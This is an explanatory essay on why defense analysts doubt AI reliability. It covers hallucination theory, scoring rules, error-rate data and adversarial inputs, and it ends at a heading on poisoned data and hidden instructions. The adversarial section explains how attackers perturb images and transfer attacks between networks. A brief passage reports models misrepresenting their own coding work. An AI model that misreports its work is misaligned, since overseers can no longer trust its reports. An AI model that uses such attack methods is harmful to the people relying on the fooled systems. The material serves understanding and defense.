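# The unreliability of current AI as an argument of military skeptics

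## What military skeptics claim about unreliable AI

Many defense analysts, officials and scholars doubt that advanced artificial intelligence is fit for war, and their most common reason is that it is unreliable. In this debate, reliability means how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated runs and across the conditions of its intended use. The doubts are mainly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Armed forces want to use machine learning for tasks ranging from contracts and translation to picking out targets. Some of these skeptics also doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a human can, will arrive soon.

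Military skeptics often make four complaints about AI's reliability. First, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, confident outputs that are false or that their sources do not support. Second, an enemy can prepare adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a system err, such as a picture with a faint pattern that changes how the software labels it. Third, performance can drop under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a target recognizer trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow. Fourth, the systems are hard to test, because nobody can try every situation that a war might produce, and a good score on the tested situations is weak evidence about the rest. The second and third complaints both concern what engineers call brittleness, a system's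 tendency to fail sharply after a slight change in its inputs or surroundings.

### How a neural network learns, and why it carries no guarantee

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks. The arithmetic is simple enough to state, and JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, set it out for Pentagon readers in JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A network consists of small computing units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ … xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

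a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The input is pixels or characters, and the output is scores, for instance one for each of a thousand kinds of object.

Training starts with random weights. The network processes an example with a known right answer y, and the error is measured, for instance as E = ½(y − a)², where a is the network's output. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many passes over thousands or millions of examples, the average error has fallen, and the engineers test the network on examples they held back.

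A language model learns in the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, the analyst Vincent Carchidi (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The dog chased the". If the network guesses "tree" and the text has "car", training adjusts the weights to make "car" more likely after those words.

This training procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and it doesn't examine inputs unlike the examples. It lowers the average error over a sample but doesn't limit the error of any single output. Engineers can't make up for this by inspecting the finished network. A programmer might read a short sorting routine and prove that it always sorts, but what a network has learned is stored in millions or billions of weights that have no meaning individually. Carchidi divides the missing guarantee into accuracy (the output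 is right for the intended use) and consistency (the same input gives the same output each time). He holds that safety-critical systems, those whose failure could kill, injure or cause serious damage, need both.

Skeptics do not always distinguish the lack of a guarantee from a high error rate, though. A network with no proof of correctness can still be right nearly every time, and whether that is reliable enough depends on the job.

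### The readiness claim and the timeline claim

Military skeptics make two different claims about unreliable AI. The readiness claim is that current AI is not reliable enough for a given military use, and the timeline claim is that its unreliability shows AGI to be many years away. A realistic trial of one system in one job can largely settle whether it is ready for that job, and a system may be ready to draft a supply contract but not to choose a target. The timeline claim needs different evidence because it is a forecast about machines that nobody has built. An analyst could expect AGI within five years and still oppose using any of today's models in weapons.

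The inference that AGI is far off because current AI is unreliable assumes that AGI would need the sort of reliability a weapon needs, and that present methods will reach that reliability slowly or never. People seldom state either premise, which makes the inference easy to draw. An early example appears in the Pentagon's instructions to JASON. The sponsors wrote that existing intelligent systems show very limited robustness in unstructured and uncertain environments, and that the department must develop the science of AGI to build robust agents. On that view, robustness and generality are nearly the same thing, so every brittle machine is evidence that generality has not been achieved.

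In a recent op-ed in *The Guardian*, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence and too little to the danger of unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. This is a complaint about AI's readiness and policymakers' priorities, and the word "hypothetical" also implies a view about timelines.

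### The JASON report of 2017

JASON wrote its report for the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The panel heard only unclassified briefings, most of them from academics, in June and July 2016, and published the report in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released. The panel was enthusiastic about deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on very large sets of data. It wrote that these networks did better than humans at some kinds of image and speech recognition, and it expected AI to become part of most future defense systems.

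JASON's main reservation was that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, evolvability and attackability. JASON borrowed a scale from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who in 1990 described how a field grows from a craft, through a commercial stage that still relies on trial and error, to professional engineering grounded in science. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

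The fourth chapter of the report explains why the ilities might be intrinsically hard for this technology, starting with the difference between a neural network's code and its weights. Programmers who take the trouble can write the code to ordinary engineering standards, but the weights depend on the training data, the order in which the data arrive and the training algorithm. Two networks built for the same job will therefore differ, and in rare cases will probably give different answers. No one can work out from the weights how a network will respond to every possible input.

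The chapter then describes images geometrically. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like static, and the images people find meaningful lie on thin, tangled surfaces within it. A network has to learn the border between the surface of pandas and the surface of gibbons, and intuition about regions on a map doesn't help people picture that border. JASON's illustration came from a 2015 experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Their network labeled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They calculated the change to the pixels that led most directly toward "gibbon" and added it at a weight of 0.007. The picture still looked like the same panda to a human, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

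JASON concluded that spaces this large will always contain pockets that a network misclassifies, and that the Defense Department probably could not tolerate mistakes that a commercial product might survive. The argument is a sound one for the existence of such pockets, but it does not show how often an ordinary photograph falls into one. An enemy who searches for the pockets is a much greater problem than errors that happen by chance.

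A later chapter covers the implications for buying and testing. Machine learning is statistical, so requirements have to mention error rates. The training data may not represent the real world well enough. Some errors are far worse than others, and commercial experience suggested that developers rarely anticipate all the bad ones, so testers should probe beyond the behavior they expect. Meeting 80% of a need might be enough for a commercial product, but many military uses would require the other 20%. JASON recommended that the Pentagon support a true discipline of AI engineering, and suggested that designers might place a network inside a larger system whose other parts supervise it.

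The panel judged AGI separately and, despite the revolution in AI, saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Its reasons, which had little to do with the ilities, were that AGI was a small research area, that the great recent advances had each come in a particular domain, and that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own. Even the most autonomous weapons of the day acted on rules, however complex, and so were not "even a small step" toward a machine that sets its own aims. People had expected success at chess and Go to require general intelligence, but machines succeeded at chess in 1997 with fast search and at Go in 2016 with fast search and deep learning. No system of 2016 could look at a street scene and discuss whether a passer-by was about to tip an accordion player, but JASON thought it by no means impossible that deep learning could do so with enough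 data on human activity.

In the appendix, JASON answered its sponsors' questions one at a time. Asked whether the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence had taken place, it replied, "Generally speaking, no." Asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what their owners wanted, it said that methods for this were immature. It did not offer either answer as a reason for the other. A summary that month from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also reported the findings separately, but added that sentient machines were far off and might remain fiction forever. JASON had not gone that far. It had described the present, and its discussion of AGI came closest to a forecast when it quoted another study group, which thought machines with lasting goals were unlikely in the near future.

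Carchidi, a firm skeptic about AI's readiness, wrote in March 2026 that the old distinction between "narrow" and "general" models looks quaint now that people apply large language models to almost anything. He wrote in the same passage that the models remain unreliable. AI can evidently become much more general while reliability and the other "ilities" lag behind, which is a problem for any argument that treats the two as one thing.

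JASON erred toward optimism about self-driving cars. It declared in its summary that deep learning had made them practical and that policy now held them back more than technology did. But in its chapter on military uses, it wrote that after millions of hours on the road, their performance was only just becoming acceptable in benign surroundings, and that a military ground vehicle would take at least another decade of hard work. The difficulties included snow, old lane markings beside new ones, careless children and windblown garbage cans. That chapter has proved more accurate than the summary. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a limited number of cities. But Carchidi recounts that when a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company halted service for the day.

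Cummings argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (February 2026) that developers who test weapons AI only in simulation risk catastrophic oversights, and that governments need physical test ranges. The history of self-driving cars complicates both sides' arguments. JASON's members listed the hard cases but underestimated, in their summary, how long these would matter. Yet the cars went into service before anyone had solved all of them.

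### Who argues what today

Most military skeptics say only that AI is not ready, but Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, specified how accurate it should be for one use. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, he imagined a soldier in the field asking a language model how to set up new equipment. VentureBeat reported that he wanted "five nines" of correctness for this, which is 99.999%, or one wrong answer in 100,000. A hallucinated instruction to join the wrong two parts could cause an explosion. Martell also worried about the work of checking answers, because people turn to a model on subjects they do not know well, where mistakes are hardest to spot, and fluent prose inclines them to believe it. He made the same point to a House subcommittee in March 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety,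 accuracy risks* (2024).

A few months before DEF CON, Martell described distribution shift in military terms to an audience of software vendors in Baltimore. "No model ever survives first contact with the world," he said, because its training data are already old when the customer gets the model. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023) reports the remark. The headline refers only to his fears that people would trust chatbots too far and that adversaries would use them for disinformation.

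He also said at DEF CON that language models do not reason, and he blamed hallucination partly on that. He was judging only the readiness of the models of 2023 and did not forecast how later ones would perform. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he told Congress AI was neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box and that officials should judge it one use at a time, and that he remained bullish about its eventual potential.

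Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the Pentagon's information systems agency, was less cautious than Martell even then. The day before Martell spoke in Baltimore, Skinner gave a speech that ChatGPT had partly written, and he told reporters that he was not generally scared. Department policy has since moved closer to Skinner's view. War on the Rocks reported in August 2026 that the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, issued that January, required offices to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, the outlet reported. Whether the technology is ready therefore matters for purchases now under way.

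Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, also limits her argument to whether AI is ready. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a ban on using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to control any weapon until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations. This condition could in principle be met next year or never, so it does not commit her to a date for AGI. She does not reject the technology outright, and lists translation, back-office work and brainstorming among its benefits.

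Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they write that defense systems already have to meet established limits on risk, and that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, should not be exempt. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to foresee. This too is a claim about readiness. They call the existential risks that AI companies invoke "speculative", which hints at a view on timelines. But their argument doesn't depend on that view, because a limit on acceptable deaths applies to the system being tested, whatever its successors may do.

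In a 2026 statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, Khlaaf went further and described hallucination as inherent to generative models because they are probabilistic. This claim is about the method used to build today's products rather than the products themselves. It needs different support, because counting errors in current models cannot show that every later model of the same family will also make too many.

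Carchidi makes the fullest version of this claim about method. Writing for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, he argues that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to work unsupervised where failure would do harm, and that benchmark scores have risen without matching guarantees of reliability. He thinks machine learning alone may never meet the standard for safety-critical use, so he asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He gives no date for AGI and declines to say whether any AI system is intelligent or can reason, calling such terms a distraction. He claims only that current systems are not ready and that the present method may be unable to make them so, though a reader who believes that AGI must be reliable could use his argument to support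 a claim about AGI timelines.

Chinese military writers have voiced many of the same doubts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. They called current AI "weak", suited to specific tasks with clear boundaries. They worried about networks that adversarial samples can deceive and systems too opaque for commanders to trust. They also worried about testing, because no one can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario and the tests can be dangerous.

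The complaint that militaries have little combat data for training AI applies especially to China, which has not fought a war in over four decades. Some authors argued that exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.

These claims are about AI's current readiness. According to Bresnick, the authors thought the narrowness of current AI limits "intelligent warfare", at least in the short term, but most still wanted the PLA to press on because they saw AI as its best chance of overtaking the United States. Bresnick acknowledges that the authors may not know of secret programs and that censorship may have removed some opinions. He also treated recommendations for improvement as signs of a present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The articles were written before language models were widely used, so they can't be used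 to judge the systems of 2026. They do show that concern about brittleness predates chatbots and is not limited to American critics of the AI industry.

Critics of the skeptics often accept that current AI is unreliable. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, acknowledges that models hallucinate, that the Pentagon often lacks clean data and that verification is hard, and it faults vendors who sell language models as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts. But it objects that some warnings rest on tests of off-the-shelf models under conditions unlike responsible use, and that waiting too long gives a less scrupulous rival the advantage. Much of the disagreement is about how much harm delay would do, which error rates alone cannot show.

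Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the plainest timeline claim in the group. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, a higher bar than matching them. He says language models produce plausible text with no concern for truth, but he bases his estimate on the argument that computers cannot care about anything or commit themselves to it, and that judgment in war depends on both. That argument would apply even to a model that never hallucinated, so Lindsay makes the timeline claim's forecast without its premise. He also expects AI to keep beating people at many specific tasks and sees an important role for it in national security organizations, so he makes no general readiness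 claim.

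## Why language models state falsehoods

Hallucination is the reliability complaint that applies most directly to language models, and researchers can now explain much of it. In May 2025 a team that included Adam Kalai of OpenAI asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that early training leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones, and that later training rewards it for guessing anyway.

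### Prediction and rare facts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, usually at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, and the network runs again on the longer text. In ordinary writing, a date nearly always follows the words "Adam Kalai's birthday is", so the network gives dates most of the probability. Unless the model has a search tool, it doesn't look the date up.

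The probabilities come from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that the training text isn't labeled true or false. More text eliminates errors where language follows a pattern, which is why large models seldom misspell a word or leave a parenthesis open. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI compares predicting them to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which even an advanced algorithm could not learn to do.

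Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose a program has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and half of those it sees are valid statements from the training text while the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this job: it counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err be the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") the share of statements that it sorts wrongly. Then

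err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text. Pretraining drives δ toward zero, because if the probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the training error. A well-trained model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones. The theorem assumes training text without a single error, and real text, which has many, should make matters worse.

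A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the share of facts in this position. It uses the fraction of observations so far that occurred exactly once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while a private person's may appear only in an obituary. Much of what a military staff would want to know, such as which bridge a unit crossed last week, probably appears rarely too.

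Language models also state falsehoods for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and got 1. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and they fail on problems that are too hard for any computer. A better model can remove some of these errors, but better reasoning can't recover a date that was missing from the training data.

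In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the 2025 paper he co-wrote as entirely theoretical. Its forerunner, which he and Kalai published in 2024, used an unusual definition of fact. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact there is anything in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper is more flexible because it lets the analyst decide which statements count as errors.

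### Why models guess instead of abstaining

After pretraining, developers train a model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable results, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think some hallucinations survive this stage because of how the field grades its tests. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores better on average by guessing, since a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this sort of grading. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

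OpenAI illustrated the effect by comparing two of its small 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

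The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c exceeds t. With t = 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same answer has an expected score of 0.8, and the model should give it.

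Testers can set the threshold according to how much an error matters in a given job. Craig Martell's demand for "five nines" when a soldier asks how to set up equipment corresponds to t = 0.99999 and a penalty of 99,999 points. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harm would be ideal but impractical, since harm varies with the user and the use. Some testers already subtract wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic scored its Mythos Preview model this way on three tests without web search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary. This is equivalent to t = 0.5, so it still rewards an answer only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

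This theory conflicts with Heidy Khlaaf's claim that hallucination is inherent to generative models. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. This soundly refutes the claim of inevitability, but the program would be too limited to use as a general assistant. They also cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Three of the paper's four authors work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being solvable. Skeptics can still reasonably ask how often a model has to decline to answer before its remaining answers are safe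 to use.

### Hallucination and abstention rates in late 2026

The most informative public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a test of factual recall. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and a model loses no points for declining to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, meaning that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part.

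The firm also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, where zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures show how often two of the leading models answer correctly and incorrectly.

| Model (autumn 2026) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
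| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than any other model on the test, but it also got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Carbon had the best net score, 54 against Fable's 46. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would still finish above zero, while Fable would finish around −130. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, since nobody had told either model about such a penalty. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, similarly ranked first in factual recall but 15th in avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

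A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the September 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis board, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer most questions. Among large models, rates are clearly falling. In the spring of 2026, the lowest rate on the board was 17% and the best accuracy was 57%. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, but it removed those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

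OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that on launch day Astra's listed rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then returned to 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and setup. On this benchmark, a few points is as much as Astra's entire rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to her that the technical documentation doesn't even give the number of questions.

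OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic test. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and ran Astra on them. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error that the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually hard and that error rates on them should be far higher than in everyday use. The test is therefore good evidence of improvement, but not of how often Astra is wrong in everyday use.

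A new model can abstain less often than the one before it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, without a search tool, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Training choices partly determine how readily a model guesses, so an armed force that has tested one version can't assume the next will abstain as often.

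### What search, citations and tools have changed

Tests of pure recall understate what models can do with help. A model with a search engine can look up a person's birthday instead of guessing, and a calculator prevents many arithmetic errors. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI's 2025 check of real ChatGPT use, found at least one major false claim in 22% of responses from its o3 model and 4.8% of those from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Both models could browse, so search alone doesn't account for the difference.

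Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under the usual grading a model still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing. In a similar test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention the problem. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. In another test, on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. These falsehoods are about the model's own work rather than the world, and they matter more as people give models longer tasks, in which early errors can also compound.

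Citations make checking easier because the reader can compare a sentence with its source without already knowing the answer. Software can do some of this checking too. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice, and the test's latest version checks every piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This grading is much harsher than the kind Kalai and colleagues criticized, and closer to how a law firm or an intelligence agency would judge the work.

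A military user may not have these aids. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports one AI company's argument that offering models only through the cloud keeps them out of weapons, because autonomous systems need to run their model on board. If the argument is right, a model running aboard a weapon might have no connection to search with, and its error rate would be closer to the rates for pure recall.

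### Cummings's case for a ban

Cummings takes the argument from hallucination furthest, proposing a ban on generative AI in weapon control until engineers can predict its errors. She starts from how much uncertainty a task involves. Keeping a drone level is a skill, and staying inside an assigned area requires following rules; existing automation does both well. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and its remote crew could not react in time. It would have needed what Cummings calls knowledge-based reasoning, the ability to make a new plan when no existing rule applies.

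Cummings places expertise above that. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant whose English sign identified it as a baby milk factory. American officials said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue about who was right. Anyone deciding on that strike had to weigh the plant's history, the chance of deception and much that nobody could know. Developers hope that language models can supply such judgment. Cummings argues that the models don't reason reliably and that hallucination adds uncertainty where there is already too much. Since risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences, she ranks generative AI in weapons as the riskiest use.

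Much of Cummings's evidence is now out of date. She counted only formally published experiments on reasoning, and most of those concerned GPT-4, a 2023 model that made workable plans without human help in about 12% of attempts. She also cites hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, and OpenAI's figures of 33% to 79% for its early 2025 models. Her statement that generative AI struggles with mathematics is the most outdated. By September 2026 Astra had solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had helped to prove a new result on the gaps between prime numbers. Cummings had not changed her view by March 2026, when she said of these systems that "they make mistakes frequently", according to *AI Dispute Between Trump Administration and Anthropic Highlights Growing Debate* from Chicago's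 Morning Answer.

Losing these numbers weakens Cummings's conclusion less than one might expect, because her condition is about predicting errors, not their average rate. A commander can work around a system that is wrong 5% of the time on a known kind of question, but may find it harder to safely use one that is wrong 1% of the time with no pattern anyone can find. Cummings thinks that nobody can eradicate hallucinations but that engineers might learn which conditions make them likely. For example, if shadows in tunnels led self-driving cars to detect objects that aren't there, brighter headlights might help.

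Seen this way, abstention partly meets Cummings's condition. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low is predicting its own errors, and testers can check the prediction by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer more than a third of the questions and got about one in twenty wrong. Cummings's claim that we still do not know why or when language models hallucinate is now too strong for questions of fact. But a model that predicts its errors well on quiz questions may not do so when it reads a blurred image of a truck. Cummings also doesn't say how good the predictions would have to be, so it's hard to tell when the ban should end.

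She also uses the word "hallucination" when a self-driving car detects an object that doesn't exist. Cars sometimes brake for these objects, and she reports that this causes about twice as many crashes as failing to detect a real object. The explanation that language models state falsehoods because some facts are rare and guesses are rewarded doesn't obviously apply to a camera system, and neither do chatbots' falling error rates.

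### Whether people can catch the errors

Cummings doubts that having a person check a model's output adds real protection when the model is used in weapons. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and then tend to accept whatever the machine recommends, a habit researchers call automation bias. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants Congress to write human-in-the-loop requirements into law, which assumes that the human does add real protection.

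The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, supports her on this. The society's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) cites a National Academies review of decades of research, which found that people who oversee automation often have a poor understanding of what it is doing, perform badly when they have to step in, and lose manual skill. The society asks Congress to bar AI from defense and other critical uses unless developers have tested it in context and given its overseers what they need to catch errors. Unlike Cummings, it treats oversight as a problem that good design could fix.

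A human check is more useful when the checker has enough time and has information that the model didn't supply. An analyst with an afternoon and the cited documents can catch most invented claims, but an operator with ten seconds and only the model's summary can do little more than agree. Human checking is therefore a good reply to the skeptics for staff work, which Cummings doesn't want to ban, but a poor one for releasing weapons at speed. Better models may make the checker's job harder, since people who see 30 sound answers in a row have less reason to examine the next one.

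### Why a low error rate can mislead

Checkers face a further difficulty when a system looks for something rare. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries contraband, and that a system detects 99% of the ships that do and raises a false alarm on 1% of the ships that don't. In a million ships, 100 carry contraband, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent ships. The chance that an alarm is right is

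99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Yet the system classified 99% of all the ships correctly. A system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of them and would be useless.

False alarms outnumber true ones because nearly all the ships are innocent. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would make an alarm right about 9% of the time, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Most hallucination tests don't measure this, because they use questions that have answers instead of having a model watch for something that is nearly always absent.

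Such a system could still be valuable to a coast guard, because it would narrow a million ships to about 10,000 for inspectors to search while missing only one smuggler in a hundred. But an alarm with a 1% chance of being right is worthless by itself for deciding whether to fire on a ship, and in a crisis a single false report can do harm, as a later section shows with a report about a Chinese ship. If a second check with the same error rates also flagged the ship, the chance would rise to about 50%, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first system's. A tired officer's check would not be independent if he looked at the same image with the machine's label already on it.

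## Inputs that an adversary has designed to mislead

A false alarm rate of 1% applies to ships that nobody has disguised. A smuggler who understood the software could try to change the odds that it flags his ship, and a wartime enemy has more reason to try and more people to assign to it. The best-known example of such an adversarial input is the panda in the JASON report, which a network labeled a gibbon after a change to the image too faint to see.

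### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the source of the panda, showed that even the simplest classifier has this weakness. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score,

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers "gibbon" when s is above zero and "panda" when it is below. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, he adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and it rises by

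Δs = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has about 150,000 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. Many classifiers turn a score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A move from −7.5 to 7.5 takes the probability of "gibbon" from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, although no value has changed by more than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

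Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If the weights are of similar size, the typical net change is ε · m · √n, or about 0.04, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the change an adversary can produce. A classifier can therefore do well on thousands of grainy test photographs and still fail on one that somebody has carefully altered.

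The sum above shows how small changes can have a large effect when there are many inputs, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable, because they aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to linear, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. A network's response bent more along the attacker's direction than along a random one.

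The same altered picture often fools several networks with different designs and training data, so an attacker can practice on his own network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, measured how much secrecy helps. The small network it tested classified 73% of a set of simple pictures correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut that to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy in this experiment, though the report warns that the figures for a real military system could be quite different.

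### Patches, poisoned data and hidden instructions

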